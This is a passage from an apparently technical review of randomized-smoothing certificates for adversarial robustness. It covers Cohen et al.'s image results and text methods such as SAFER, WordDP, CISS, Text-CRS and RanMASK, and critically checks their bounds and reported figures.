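*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) examines two weaknesses of the sampling step. One is that the Clopper-Pearson limit is conservative. It never fails for true probabilities above α^(1/n), although the procedure permits a failure rate of α. Voráček corrects this by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the calculation, which makes the failure rate exactly α and gives larger radii, especially near the cap. For example, when all 100,000 samples agree and the random number is 0.5, the radius is 3.84σ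 instead of 3.81σ.

The fixed sample size also wastes computation. Ten samples may be enough to show that the procedure won't certify an input, but it still draws the other 99,990. If 100,000 samples fall just short, the researcher can't draw more and test again, because each additional test is another chance of a false certificate. Voráček uses confidence sequences, which give limits that are valid at every sample size at once. The researcher can then fix the radius of interest in advance and stop sampling once the limits show whether the input can be certified at that radius.

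### Training the base classifier with noise

The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so a typical noise vector has a length of about √150,528 × σ ≈ 388σ. That is roughly 100 times the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify. A network trained only on clean images may do badly on images this noisy.

Cohen and colleagues therefore follow Lecuyer and colleagues in training f on images with added Gaussian noise. They keep the labels and minimise the ordinary loss, which they show approximately maximises the probability that f classifies noisy images correctly. The noise level in training should match the level used for certification. In their tests, training with more or less noise than this lowered certified accuracy, and too little seemed worse than too much.

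Augmentation is more useful here than it was for Jia and colleagues' text models, because smoothing only requires the model to classify randomly noised inputs well, which is what augmentation trains it to do. The theorem then extends the model's average behaviour under noise to a guarantee for the worst change within the radius.

Later work often removes the noise before classifying the image, using a diffusion model (a network trained to turn noise into images). *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) finds that this model estimates the noise inaccurately, so that at larger radii the cleaned images differ from those the base classifier was trained on. Training the base classifier to handle these errors gave a certified accuracy of 92.0% on handwritten digits at a radius of 1.25, compared with 89.8% for the best earlier method.

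### Reporting accuracy at each radius

An IBP certificate for a review covers a fixed attack set, so each model has a single certified accuracy. CERTIFY returns a separate radius for each image, so certified accuracy is a curve that depends on the radius. For each radius r, Cohen and colleagues report the share of test images for which the procedure returns the correct class and a certified radius of at least r. Abstentions and wrong answers both count as failures. They call this share the approximate certified accuracy, because each certificate may be false with probability up to α. They also derive a correction for the whole test set, which made a negligible difference.

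Every σ defines a different smoothed classifier and so has its own curve. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues used ResNet-50, a standard image network with 50 layers, and obtained these results:

| Noise level | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 2.5 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
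| σ = 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 15% | 12% |

The column for radius 0 shows the smoothed classifier's accuracy on unaltered images. The first row contains the paper's best-known result. With σ = 0.25, the classifier is correct on 67% of the images and certifiably correct on 49% at a radius of 0.5. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to a radius of 1.0 could change one value by the full 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 values by 8 levels each. At a radius of 0.5, the attacker could change those 1,000 values by only 4 levels each.

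The sudden zeros occur because the number of samples caps the radius that the procedure can return. With σ = 0.25, the cap is 0.95, which applies even to an image on which all 100,000 samples agree. The cap is 1.91 for σ = 0.50 and 3.81 for σ = 1.00. A drop to zero at one of these radii therefore doesn't show that attacks begin to succeed there.

The same calculation reveals an error in the summary table at the front of the paper, which lists the best σ for each radius. For a radius of 2.0, the table gives σ = 0.50, with a certified accuracy of 19% and a standard accuracy of 57%, but σ = 0.50 cannot certify a radius above 1.91. The full results in the appendix show a certified accuracy at this radius of 0% for σ = 0.50 and 19% for σ = 1.00, which has a standard accuracy of 44%. The row should therefore list σ = 1.00 and a standard accuracy of 44%, so certifying the larger radius lowers standard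 accuracy considerably more than the table indicates.

Choosing the best σ for each radius also produces a curve that no single classifier achieves, because the developer has to pick one σ before knowing how large an attack will be. The classifier that is certifiably correct on 12% of images at a radius of 3.0 classifies only 44% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 67% on the curve.

Certification took 110 seconds per ImageNet image, so Cohen and colleagues tested only 500 images, every hundredth one in the validation set. This took about 15 hours for each σ, and all 50,000 images would have taken about 64 days. Jia and colleagues' interval bounds were more than 20,000 times faster per example, though on far smaller networks. With 500 images, the 49% has a sampling error of about 2.2 percentage points. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports results on only 250 images,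 which makes the sampling error larger. It also uses 10,000 samples for the radius, which lowers the cap to 3.20σ at the same α.

On CIFAR-10, where other certified methods were practical, Cohen et al. (2019) compared smoothing with the certified training method of Wong et al. (2018). Smoothing with a 110-layer network had higher certified accuracy at every radius. Much of this could be due to the larger network, so they also smoothed the same small network that the older method used. Smoothing still did better at all but the smallest radii. Cohen et al. attribute this to the older method's training, which restricts the network so heavily that many of its weights become zero, whereas training with noise does not restrict it this way. The older method's certificates hold with certainty, while each smoothing certificate has a failure probability of up to 0.001.

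Some papers reduce the curve to one number, the average certified radius, counting the radius as zero for misclassified images. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, prove that a trivial classifier can make this average arbitrarily large. In a balanced ten-class test, a classifier that gives every image the same class is right on one image in ten, and it gets the largest radius that the sample size allows for each of those images. Taking more samples raises the average without making the classifier more useful. Sun and colleagues also found that the training methods behind recent gains in the average consistently made models less robust on difficult images. They recommend reporting the distribution of p_A over the test set instead.

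### Why the theorem does not apply directly to words

Words are discrete, so one can't add Gaussian noise to them directly. The number a computer stores for each word is only an index, so adding 0.3 to word 4,102 doesn't produce a slightly different word.

One could add the noise to the word vectors instead. If f takes word vectors as input, the theorem applies unchanged, and the certificate covers every change to the vectors with a total length below R. But this distance has no agreed meaning for texts, because it depends on which word vectors the model uses and on their scale. Multiplying all the vectors and σ by ten would multiply every certified radius by ten without making the model more robust to synonyms.

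Covering many substitutions at once would also take a lot of noise. Suppose each replacement moves a word's vector by a distance of 1. Changing 100 words then moves the text by √100 = 10. With 100,000 samples, the certified radius is capped at 3.81σ even if f gives the same answer every time, so σ must be at least 2.6 to cover that distance. Each coordinate of each word vector would then receive noise 2.6 times as large as the whole distance between a word and its synonym, which could hide differences between unrelated words as well.

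The certified region also has the wrong shape, because it is a ball that extends equally far in all directions, while the permitted replacements for a word are a few separate points. Adding or deleting words is a further problem because it changes the length of the text, and Euclidean distance isn't defined between lists of different lengths.

The theorem's proof depends much less on Gaussian noise than its formula does. The opponent in the proof needs only the distributions of random variants of the original and altered inputs, and ranks the variants by how much more likely they are under one distribution than the other. Voráček notes that smoothing makes no assumptions about the model, so researchers can adapt methods designed for changes to a few pixels to defend language models against changes to letters, words or tokens. For word substitutions, the variants can be texts with randomly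 chosen synonyms, and the certificate then depends on how much the variants of two texts overlap.

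## Random sampling over synonyms

Smoothing a text classifier requires a way to draw random variants of a text and a bound on how much the answers can change when an attacker alters the text first. Ye and colleagues provided both in SAFER. As in Jia and colleagues' work, the attacker may replace every word with a listed synonym. Ye and colleagues retrained Jia and colleagues' model as a baseline, and took the smoothed classifier and the use of certified accuracy from Cohen and colleagues.

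### The sampling sets

SAFER replaces each word x of the text with a word drawn uniformly and independently from its sampling set P_x, which includes x itself. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the base classifier assigns most often to the resulting texts.

The sampling set differs from the substitution set. An attacker picks a word from the substitution set, and the defender then draws a random word from that word's sampling set. The defence works best if a word and its synonyms have nearly the same sampling set, because the attacker's choice then has little effect on the base classifier's input.

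Ye and colleagues therefore make the sampling sets larger than the substitution sets. They start from x and use the synonym table to collect its synonyms, the synonyms of those words, and so on, until they have the whole linked group. If the group has at most K words, the sampling set is the whole group. Otherwise, it is the K words in the group whose vectors are most similar to that of x. The default is K = 100. A word and its synonyms belong to the same linked group, so their sampling sets have the same size, which the proof requires.

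They train the base classifier on random variants drawn in the same way. For BERT, they adjust only the top layer's weights.

### How far an attacker can move the answers

Suppose the attacker replaces "dull" with "boring". Each word has a sampling set of 100 words, and the two sets have 95 words in common. Each of those 95 words has a probability of 1/100 before and after the attack, so the two distributions share 95% of their mass. For each word x, SAFER records the smallest overlap with the sampling set of any synonym x′ that the attacker could choose:

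q_x = min over x′ of |P_x ∩ P_x′| / |P_x|

Across the whole text, a variant can arise from both the original and the altered text only if each of its words lies in both sampling sets for that position. Since the draws are independent, the total probability of these shared variants is the product of the overlaps at the changed positions. Each shared variant is equally likely under both texts because the sampling sets have matching sizes.

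The base classifier gives a particular variant the same label whichever text it came from. The shared variants therefore contribute equally to each class before and after the attack, and only the remaining probability can shift. For an attacker who may change every word, this remainder is at most

q_X = 1 − (product of q_x over all positions)

If the attacker can change at most R words, the product includes only the R smallest overlaps. The notation is confusing because q_x and q_X look alike, but q_x measures overlap and should be high, while q_X measures possible change and should be low.

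No class's probability can rise or fall by more than q_X. In the worst case, the correct class loses q_X and the runner-up gains q_X, so a certificate requires

p_A − p_B > 2q_X

where p_A is the probability of the correct class on random variants of the original text and p_B that of the runner-up. With two classes, this means that p_A must exceed 0.5 + q_X.

### What the test demands

The true probabilities are unknown, so Ye and colleagues estimate them from n = 5,000 variants and allow for sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an observed average can stray from the true one. With C classes and failure probability α, the observed lead minus 2q_X must exceed

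2 · √( (ln(1/α) + ln C) / (2n) )

They set α to 0.01, ten times Cohen and colleagues' usual value. For two classes, the additional margin is 0.046.

If a text has three changeable words with an overlap of 0.95 each, q_X is 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.143. The observed lead must then be more than 0.286 + 0.046 = 0.332 (with unrounded values, 0.331), so about 66.6% of the samples must get the correct label. The requirement rises quickly with the number of such words:

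| Changeable words with overlap 0.95 | q_X | Share of samples that must be correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 57.3% |
| 3 | 0.143 | 66.6% |
| 5 | 0.226 | 74.9% |
| 10 | 0.401 | 92.4% |
| 12 | 0.460 | 98.3% |
| 20 | 0.642 | impossible |

Certification is possible for at most 12 words. With 20 words, even a classifier that labels every variant correctly gets no certificate, because 2q_X is 1.28 and the lead can't exceed 1.

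Cohen and colleagues' CERTIFY uses an exact binomial bound, which is tighter than Hoeffding's inequality when the samples are nearly unanimous. If all 5,000 samples agree, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of 0.977 for p_A, while the exact method gives 0.999. Using the exact method would raise the limit only from 12 words to 13, so the overlaps affect the limit far more than the choice of bound does.

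### Why long reviews can still get certificates

IMDB reviews average 229 words, and judging by the table, texts that long seem impossible to certify. If K is 100 and a word belongs to a larger group, its overlap is a multiple of 1/100, so the highest value below 1 is 0.99. Even at 0.99, no text with more than 64 such words could be certified.

Certificates for long reviews therefore depend on words with an overlap of exactly 1. A word without synonyms has this overlap because an attacker cannot replace it. So does every word in a linked group of at most 100 words, because each member's sampling set is the whole group. Replacing one member with another leaves the distribution of random variants unchanged, so these words add nothing to q_X, however many the review contains.

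For these words, the certificate also covers replacements outside the substitution sets. If A is a synonym of B and B of C, it covers replacing A with C, even if the table doesn't list them as synonyms.

The smoothed classifier can't distinguish between members of a small group, so two reviews that differ only in such words get identical probabilities for every class. Giving linked words one shared vector has a similar effect without random sampling, and when Jia and colleagues tried it, "good" and "bad" ended up in the same group. The limit of K words prevents SAFER from merging large groups entirely, because each word's sampling set includes only the words closest to it. "Good" and "bad" can therefore belong to the same large group and still have different sampling sets.

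Ye and colleagues varied K for a CNN on IMDB:

| K | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% | 22.9 points |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% | 11.2 points |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% | 6.9 points |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% | 4.9 points |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% | 2.4 points |

With K = 20, the classifier is accurate, but the overlaps are too small to certify many of its predictions. With K = 1,000, nearly every correct prediction is certified, but random replacement removes so much information that clean accuracy is only 67.54%, on a task where always giving the same answer would score 50%. If K exceeded the size of the largest group, q_X would be zero for every text, and the classifier would treat all linked words as interchangeable.

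Zhao, Ma, Dong and colleagues found the same trade-off in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022). When they increased SAFER's noise to gain robustness, its clean accuracy fell from 96% to 82%. They also criticize SAFER's sampling for connecting many words with unrelated meanings.

### The certified accuracies

Ye and colleagues tested on 1,250 IMDB reviews and 6,500 Amazon reviews, all chosen at random. They retrained both interval-bound baselines for 60 epochs on IMDB and 100 on Amazon, and trained their own models for 10 epochs on IMDB and 20 on Amazon.

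| Method | Model | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, retrained | CNN | 79.74% | 14.00% |
| Huang and colleagues, retrained | CNN | 78.74% | 12.36% |
| SAFER | CNN | 81.16% | 24.92% |
| SAFER | character-level CNN | 82.03% | not reported |
| SAFER | BERT | 87.35% | not reported |

The 79.74% is higher than the 74.2% that Jia and colleagues published for their CNN, but the two figures come from different substitution sets and test reviews. Ye and colleagues also don't explain how they applied Huang and colleagues' method, which was designed for a few changed words, to an attacker who may change every word.

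With the same kind of model, SAFER's advantage on IMDB is 1.4 points, or about 18 reviews. Each figure has a sampling error of about 1.1 points, so this is weak evidence that sampling certifies CNNs better than interval bounds do. (None of the IMDB percentages corresponds to a whole number of reviews out of 1,250, so the sample may have been a slightly different size.)

The BERT result is more important because BERT is more accurate and interval bounds fail on it. SAFER also works with models that take characters or parts of words as input, whereas Jia and colleagues' interval method needs one vector per word. The 7.6-point lead over the retrained baseline comes partly from the better model and partly from the certificate.

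A failure probability of 1% per review has little effect on the 87.35%. Only reviews that don't meet the condition can get a false certificate, and the sample has about 160 of them, so the expected number of false certificates is less than two.

On Amazon, SAFER's lead of 10.9 points is far larger than the sampling error, but all three certified accuracies are low. The task has five classes, so if they were equally common in the test sample, a classifier that always gave the same answer would have a certified accuracy of 20%. Both baselines are below that, and SAFER is only about five points above it. Ye and colleagues don't report clean accuracy on Amazon, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from wrong predictions and how much from correct predictions that could not be certified.

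### In what sense the bound is tight

Ye and colleagues prove that the bound is the tightest possible using only p_A, p_B and the overlaps. Like Cohen and colleagues, they do this by constructing a worst-case base classifier. They take the most damaging altered text and divide the random variants into those that can come from only the original, only the altered text, or both.

When p_A is at least q_X, the worst-case classifier does the following:

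- It gives the correct label to every variant that only the original can produce. These have a total probability of q_X.
- It gives the runner-up's label to every variant that only the altered text can produce, which also have a total probability of q_X.
- Among the shared variants, it gives the correct label to a share p_A − q_X of the total probability and the runner-up's label to a share p_B.

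On the original text, the two classes have probabilities p_A and p_B, exactly as measured. On the altered text, they have p_A − q_X and p_B + q_X, so both reach the limits of the bound. (The published definition of this classifier has an intersection sign where the argument needs a union. Read literally, no variant meets the condition for the correct label, and the definition allows any label for the variants that should have met it.)

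A trained network is unlikely to behave as badly as the bound allows. Suppose the attacker changes twenty words with an overlap of 0.95 each. About 64% of the altered text's variants contain at least one word that the original couldn't have produced at that position, and the bound allows the classifier to misclassify all of them. But on average a variant contains only one such word, and 92% of variants contain at most two. It would be very unusual for a sentiment classifier to change its prediction on a long review whenever one such word appeared.

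The lack of a certificate for this text therefore gives little evidence about whether an attack would succeed. Tightness means only that a better certificate requires either different sampling sets or more information about the base classifier, such as how its answers depend on the number of unfamiliar words.

### WordDP: a certificate from differential privacy

*Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2021) proposes WordDP, which limits the ratio between probabilities instead of their difference. A random procedure is ε-differentially private if changing one record in a database can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. WordDP treats the text as the database and its words as the records, much as Lecuyer and colleagues did with an image and its pixels.

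To classify a text X when the attacker may change up to L words, the procedure picks a random text X′ that differs from X in at most L synonyms. It favours texts on which the base classifier's scores are close to its scores on X. Each candidate has a utility

u(X′) = exp(−‖f(X′) − f(X)‖₁)

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between the class scores. The procedure picks X′ with probability proportional to exp(ε · u(X′) / (2Δu)). Wang and colleagues take the utility to lie between e⁻¹ and 1, so Δu, the most it can change between two inputs, is 1 − e⁻¹ ≈ 0.63. This way of sampling is called the exponential mechanism.

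The prediction is the class with the highest average score over the sampled texts. If the mechanism is ε-differentially private, an attack can divide the correct class's average score by at most e^ε and multiply any other class's by at most e^ε. The text therefore gets a certificate if

average score of the correct class > e^(2ε) · highest average score of any other class

In practice, the left side is a lower confidence limit and the right side uses upper limits. With two classes and no sampling error, the correct class needs an average score above 0.73 for ε = 0.5, 0.88 for ε = 1 and 0.95 for ε = 1.5. This agrees with the experiments, in which almost no IMDB review got a certificate once ε reached about 1.5.

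Computing the exact probabilities would require running the model on every candidate text. Wang and colleagues instead draw n candidates uniformly and weight each candidate's scores by exp(ε · u / (2Δu)), which takes n + 1 runs of the model.

### Does the WordDP certificate hold?

The privacy argument compares the mechanism's choices on the original and altered texts, so both texts need the same list of candidates. Limiting the number of changed words makes the lists differ. Suppose the limit L is 1, the text is "dull film", and the synonyms are "boring" for "dull" and "movie" for "film". The candidates are "dull film", "boring film" and "dull movie". If the attacker submits "boring film", the candidates are "boring film", "dull film" and "boring movie". The probability of producing "dull movie" is then positive for the original text and zero for the altered text, and multiplying zero by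 any factor e^ε still gives zero.

The gap closes if L covers the whole text and all words in a synonym list have that same list, as Wang and colleagues assume. Real lists overlap without being identical, which is why linking them produces such large groups. If the assumption did hold, the privacy mechanism would be unnecessary, because uniform sampling alone would give the original and altered texts the same variants, as it does for SAFER's small groups.

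The experiments used an LSTM on IMDB and AG News, attacked with PWWS. Wang and colleagues report conditional accuracy, the share of certified texts whose attacked versions still get the correct label:

| | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| WordDP, best setting | 97.2% | 71.9% |
| SAFER, rerun | 72.7% | 64.7% |

WordDP is reportedly almost always right on unaltered text, so these figures would be nearly 100% if every attack stayed within the certified substitutions. But it misclassified more than a quarter of the certified AG News items after the attack. PWWS takes synonyms from WordNet and also swaps named entities, so some replacements probably lay outside the certified lists. That may explain SAFER's results too. The experiments can't show whether WordDP's errors came from such replacements or from a flaw in its certificate.

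The same table includes accuracies of 82.3% and 90.9% for DNE, the empirical defence of Zhou and colleagues. These cover all attacked texts, whereas WordDP's figures exclude every text without a certificate, which makes the task easier. Wang and colleagues also say that Jia and colleagues' method has no robustness guarantee, but its interval bounds give certificates that hold with certainty.

The WordDP paper mainly criticizes SAFER for slow certification. Certifying an IMDB review took an average of 230.35 seconds with SAFER and 6.25 seconds with WordDP. On AG News, the averages were 96.68 and 3.21 seconds. The paper attributes SAFER's slowness to computing the intersections of synonym sets.

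This seems to be a problem with the implementation. The overlap q_x depends only on the word and the synonym table, so a developer can compute the set intersections once for the whole vocabulary. Certifying a new review then requires multiplying stored numbers and running the base classifier on 5,000 variants, which still takes significant computation.

### CISS: adding noise after an encoder

*UniT* (Ye, Yin and colleagues, 2023) divides certified training against synonyms into methods that work with discrete words and methods that work in a continuous latent space (the vectors inside a network). SAFER and WordDP work with discrete words. Zhao and colleagues' CISS (Causal Intervention by Semantic Smoothing) adds Gaussian noise in a latent space, so it can use Cohen and colleagues' theorem directly.

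Noise on word vectors gives a certified radius that doesn't correspond to any particular list of synonyms. CISS makes the connection with interval bounds:

1. A shallow CNN, the encoder, turns the text x into a vector s(x). Interval bound propagation gives limits l_j and u_j for each coordinate of this vector, valid for every text in the attack set.
2. The certifier computes the distance D from s(x) to the furthest corner of the resulting box:

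D = √( Σ max(u_j − s_j, s_j − l_j)² )

3. The procedure adds Gaussian noise to s(x) many times and passes each noisy vector to the rest of the model, which includes BERT. From the answers it computes Cohen and colleagues' certified radius R.
4. If R is at least D, the text gets a certificate, because the encoder can't map any permitted variant to a point outside the radius.

Suppose the encoder outputs two numbers, (1.0, 0.5), and the interval bounds are 0.4 to 1.2 for the first and 0.3 to 1.0 for the second. The largest possible shifts are 0.6 and 0.5, so D = √(0.36 + 0.25) ≈ 0.78. With σ = 1, the text is certified if the lower limit on the correct class's probability is at least about 78.3%.

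This division of labour avoids the main weakness of each route. The interval bounds pass only through a shallow network, so they stay usable, and the sampling handles BERT, which needs no bounds of its own. Training minimises the ordinary loss on noisy vectors plus a penalty of

γ · max(0, D − R + m)

where γ sets the weight of the penalty and m is a safety margin. The penalty narrows the encoder's box and enlarges the radius together. It also makes the choice of σ less important, since the encoder can adjust the scale of its vectors to the noise. When Zhao and colleagues varied σ from 0.5 to 4, certified accuracy on Yelp reviews stayed between 90.1% and 90.5%.

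The experiments used Jia and colleagues' substitution table without the language-model filter and let the attacker change any number of words. The failure probability was 0.001, and 30,000 samples were used to estimate the radius.

| Certified accuracy | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds, CNN | 83.81% | 68.60% |
| Interval bounds, BERT | no usable bound | no usable bound |
| SAFER, BERT | 80.63% | 69.20% |
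| CISS, BERT | 90.58% | 76.45% |

SAFER with BERT scores 18 points lower on IMDB here than in its own paper. A likely reason is that the two tests use different substitution tables, since a table with more links produces larger groups and smaller overlaps. CISS's lead over SAFER in this test may depend partly on the table.

The CISS certificate covers only the substitutions in the substitution table. On Yelp, CISS had an accuracy of 80.7% when Zhao and colleagues combined word substitutions with changes to sentence structure, and 83.1% when they combined them with random insertions, deletions and repetitions. They label these figures certified accuracy in the caption of their results table but treat them as empirical results in the text. The interval bounds don't cover these additional changes, so an attack that rewrites a sentence can move s(x) outside the box.

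The method's name comes from a causal interpretation. Zhao and colleagues argue that models rely on features that correlate with the label without determining it, such as a reviewer's use of jargon, and that noise removes the influence of these features. The certificate follows from the interval bounds and the smoothing theorem, so it holds whether or not this interpretation is right.

### Sampling close synonyms more often

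SAFER gives all 100 words in a sampling set the same probability, so a distant relative of the original word appears as often as a near-perfect synonym. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, consider this unrealistic. They rank each word's synonyms by similarity and draw the closer ones more often, using a staircase distribution whose probability falls in steps. (*CluCERT* takes another approach for large language models. *CluCERT* samples synonyms, groups the resulting texts by meaning and keeps only the largest group.)

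The certificate in *Text-CRS* has a radius measured in steps of rank. Replacing a word with its closest synonym uses one step, replacing it with its fourth-closest uses four, and the radius limits the total over the text. Zhang and colleagues reran SAFER and CISS on 500 test examples per dataset. With BERT on IMDB, they obtained these certified accuracies:

| Noise level | SAFER | CISS | *Text-CRS* |
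|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.4% | 84.8% | 89.6% |
| Medium | 82.8% | 82.4% | 83.6% |
| High | 75.8% | 84.0% | 78.8% |

They write that their method is more accurate than both rivals in all settings. Their results contain two exceptions: CISS at high noise in the table above, and SAFER with an LSTM on Amazon at low noise (82.8% against 82.6%).

A more serious problem is that the certificates cover different attacks. Low noise here means 50 synonyms per word. With 100,000 samples and a failure probability of 0.001, the formula in *Text-CRS* allows a radius of at most about 89 steps, even if every sample gets the same label. IMDB reviews average 215 words in this test, so the certificate can't cover replacing every word in a review of that length, even with its closest synonym. SAFER's own condition covers any listed synonym at every position. The 3.2-point lead at low noise therefore doesn't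 establish that staircase sampling gives the stronger guarantee.

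## Certifying against unknown synonyms, insertions and deletions

The certificates of Jia and colleagues and of Ye and colleagues hold only for replacements on a list the defender drew up in advance. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, object that attackers don't have to use that list. TextFooler chooses from 50 neighbours per word, BERT-Attack uses BERT to generate words that fit the sentence, and DeepWordBug misspells words, for example "fo0tba1l" for "football". A list made in advance is unlikely to contain all of these replacements.

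Their method, RanMASK, needs no list. The attacker may replace a word with anything at all, but has a word budget of d words.

### Voting over masked copies

To classify a text of n words, RanMASK makes many copies of it and hides most of the words in each one:

1. Choose s of the n positions at random, with every choice equally likely.
2. Replace the words at all other positions with a mask token, the placeholder that BERT and similar models learned to fill in during pretraining.
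3. Run the base classifier on each copy and return the most frequent class.

Zeng and colleagues train the base classifier on texts masked in the same way, so that it learns to classify a text from a few scattered words.

A changed word has no effect on a copy in which it is masked. If all d changed words are masked, the original and the altered text produce the same copy, and the base classifier gives it the same label. The chance of this is

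C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s positions out of n.

If a text has 40 words, five of them changed, and each copy leaves four words visible, the chance that a copy shows none of the changed words is (35 · 34 · 33 · 32) / (40 · 39 · 38 · 37) ≈ 0.573. The other 42.7% of copies show at least one changed word, and in the worst case all of those that were labeled correctly before the change are now labeled incorrectly. The correct class is certain to keep its majority only if its probability on the original text is above 0.5 + 0.427 = 0.927.

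The masking has to be heavy for this to work. With the same text and five changed words:

| Words left visible | Chance that no changed word is visible | Probability the correct class needs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.763 | 73.7% |
| 4 | 0.573 | 92.7% |
| 6 | 0.423 | impossible |
| 8 | 0.306 | impossible |

### Beta is an estimate, not a bound

Zeng and colleagues consider this condition too strict. Some of the copies that show a changed word had the wrong label to begin with, and the attacker gains nothing from them. Write Δ for the chance that at least one changed word is visible (0.427 in the example), and β (beta) for the share of those copies that got the correct label before the attack. The correct class can then lose at most βΔ, so the condition becomes

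p_A − βΔ > 0.5

The proof is correct, but β depends on which words the attacker changes, which the defender doesn't know. A safe certificate would need the largest β over every possible set of d positions. Zeng and colleagues instead estimate β by averaging over randomly chosen positions. They find that the average is almost identical to p_A, and then use the observed share of correct labels in place of β.

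The near-identity was inevitable. If d positions are chosen at random, every copy has the same probability Δ of showing at least one of them, whatever its label. The average of β over all sets of d positions is therefore exactly p_A, so the experiment gives no information about the sets a deliberate attacker would choose.

In the example, the substitution lowers the required probability from 92.7% to about 87.3% (0.5/0.573), which can produce false certificates. Suppose five words of a 40-word text carry most of its meaning. The base classifier is correct on every copy that shows at least one of them and on 82.5% of the rest, so p_A is 0.90. RanMASK computes 0.90 × 0.573 ≈ 0.516 and issues a certificate for five changed words, even after allowing for sampling error in p_A. But an attacker who replaces those five words could make the base classifier misclassify every copy that shows any of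 them. The correct class would then keep only 0.825 × 0.573 ≈ 47% of the votes and, with two classes, would lose.

RanMASK's published certificates are therefore estimates of robustness, and the 5% failure probability that Zeng and colleagues state for them is not guaranteed. Setting β to 1 restores the guarantee but reduces the budget. It is not known how many of the published certificates would still hold after that change.

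### Five words or four?

Zeng and colleagues tested 1,000 examples each from AG News and SST-2, using RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, as the base classifier. They report the median certified budget, counting misclassified texts as failures. By their figures, over half of the AG News examples are certified against any change to five words, and over half of the SST-2 examples against any change to two.

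Both numbers are probably one too high. The printed certification routine raises d until the test fails and then returns that d, which is the first budget it could not certify. The results contain the same error. With 20% of the words masked on SST-2, a single changed word remains visible in 80% of the copies, so even a classifier that is always right on the original could keep only 20% of the votes. Yet the table gives a median of one word for this setting. With 60% masked on AG News, it gives a median of two words, though at most about 36% of the votes could survive two changes.

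A rerun by other researchers, reported in *CERT-ED*, fits this explanation. *CERT-ED* lists medians of 2, 4 and 4 words for RanMASK on AG News at masking rates of 80%, 90% and 95%, whereas Zeng and colleagues list 3, 5 and 5. Differences in training could explain some of this, but a gap of exactly one word at all three rates points to the counting error. If so, the medians to cite would be four words for AG News and one for SST-2, and they would still depend on the estimated β used in the published run.

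Masking reduced clean accuracy more on SST-2 than on AG News. On AG News, accuracy fell from 96.2% with 40% of the words masked to 91.1% with 90% masked. On SST-2, it fell from 92.4% with 20% masked to 81.4% with 80% masked, and at 90% the model did no better than guessing. A news item usually has several words that reveal its topic, while the sentiment of a sentence may depend on only one or two, which heavy masking nearly always hides.

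### Why voting flatters attack accuracy

The smoothed classifier can count one vote per copy, as the certificate requires, or add up the base classifier's scores across the copies. Zeng and colleagues attacked both versions on AG News and got very different results.

RanMASK can certify almost nothing when only 5% of the words are masked. Its accuracy under the TextFooler attack was still 68.6% with voting, compared with 13.2% when it added up the scores. SAFER's accuracy fell from 78.6% to 26.1% when it added up the scores instead of voting.

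TextFooler changes one word at a time and keeps the change that most lowers the score of the correct class. When nearly every copy votes the same way, changing a single word doesn't alter the count, so the search has nothing to guide its next step. The search then fails even though the model is no more robust, and an attack that changed several words at once might succeed. Zeng and colleagues recommend summing the scores instead of counting votes when testing a defence. At a masking rate of 90%, where RanMASK does have sizeable certificates, the gap between voting (51.9%) and summed scores (47.3%) was smaller.

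They also tried masking improbable words more often, since a language model tends to assign low probability to an attacker's replacements. On SST-2, this raised accuracy under TextFooler from 12.9% to 23.4%. The certificate doesn't apply to this version, because its formula assumes that every set of positions is equally likely to be masked.

### Text-CRS: different noise for each kind of change

RanMASK compares two texts position by position, so it handles changes in length poorly. Zeng and colleagues concede that it can't certify against deleted words. They argue that in theory it covers inserted words, if one adds a blank to the original text wherever the attacker inserted a word. But the text with blanks differs from the input that the procedure certified, and the defender doesn't know where to put the blanks.

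Zhang and colleagues designed *Text-CRS* to cover four kinds of change, with a separate kind of random noise and a separately trained model for each:

| Change to the text | Random variants | What the certificate limits |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym substitution | close synonyms drawn more often than distant ones | total number of steps down the synonym rankings |
| Reordering | words shuffled within groups | total number of places the words move |
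| Insertion | whole text shuffled, Gaussian noise added to the word vectors | places moved, and total length of the change to the vectors |
| Deletion | whole text shuffled, each word blanked with probability p | places moved, and number of deleted words |

For reordering, the radius is λ(p_A − p_B), where λ is the group size. With groups of ten words and p_A − p_B = 0.9, the radius is 9. Swapping two neighbouring words moves each of them one place, so a radius of 9 covers four such swaps.

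Insertions are harder to certify against because one new word shifts every word after it. In *Text-CRS*, Zhang and colleagues represent an insertion by placing the new word at the end and then moving it into position. Suppose a text of 40 words fills the model's whole input and the attacker inserts a word at the front. The new word moves 39 places and 39 old words move one place each, for a total of 78, but the reordering radius can't exceed 40. By the same calculation, no text longer than two words can be certified against a one-word insertion at the front. *CERT-ED* likewise calls the edit-distance certificates of *Text-CRS* vacuous for texts of more than two words.

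The limit on places moved seems to come from the theorem, not the classifier. A complete shuffle erases the word order, so two texts with the same words in different orders have the same random variants. The smoothed classifier then can't be sensitive to order, so the limit is unnecessary. The certificate would still have to cover the new word's vector.

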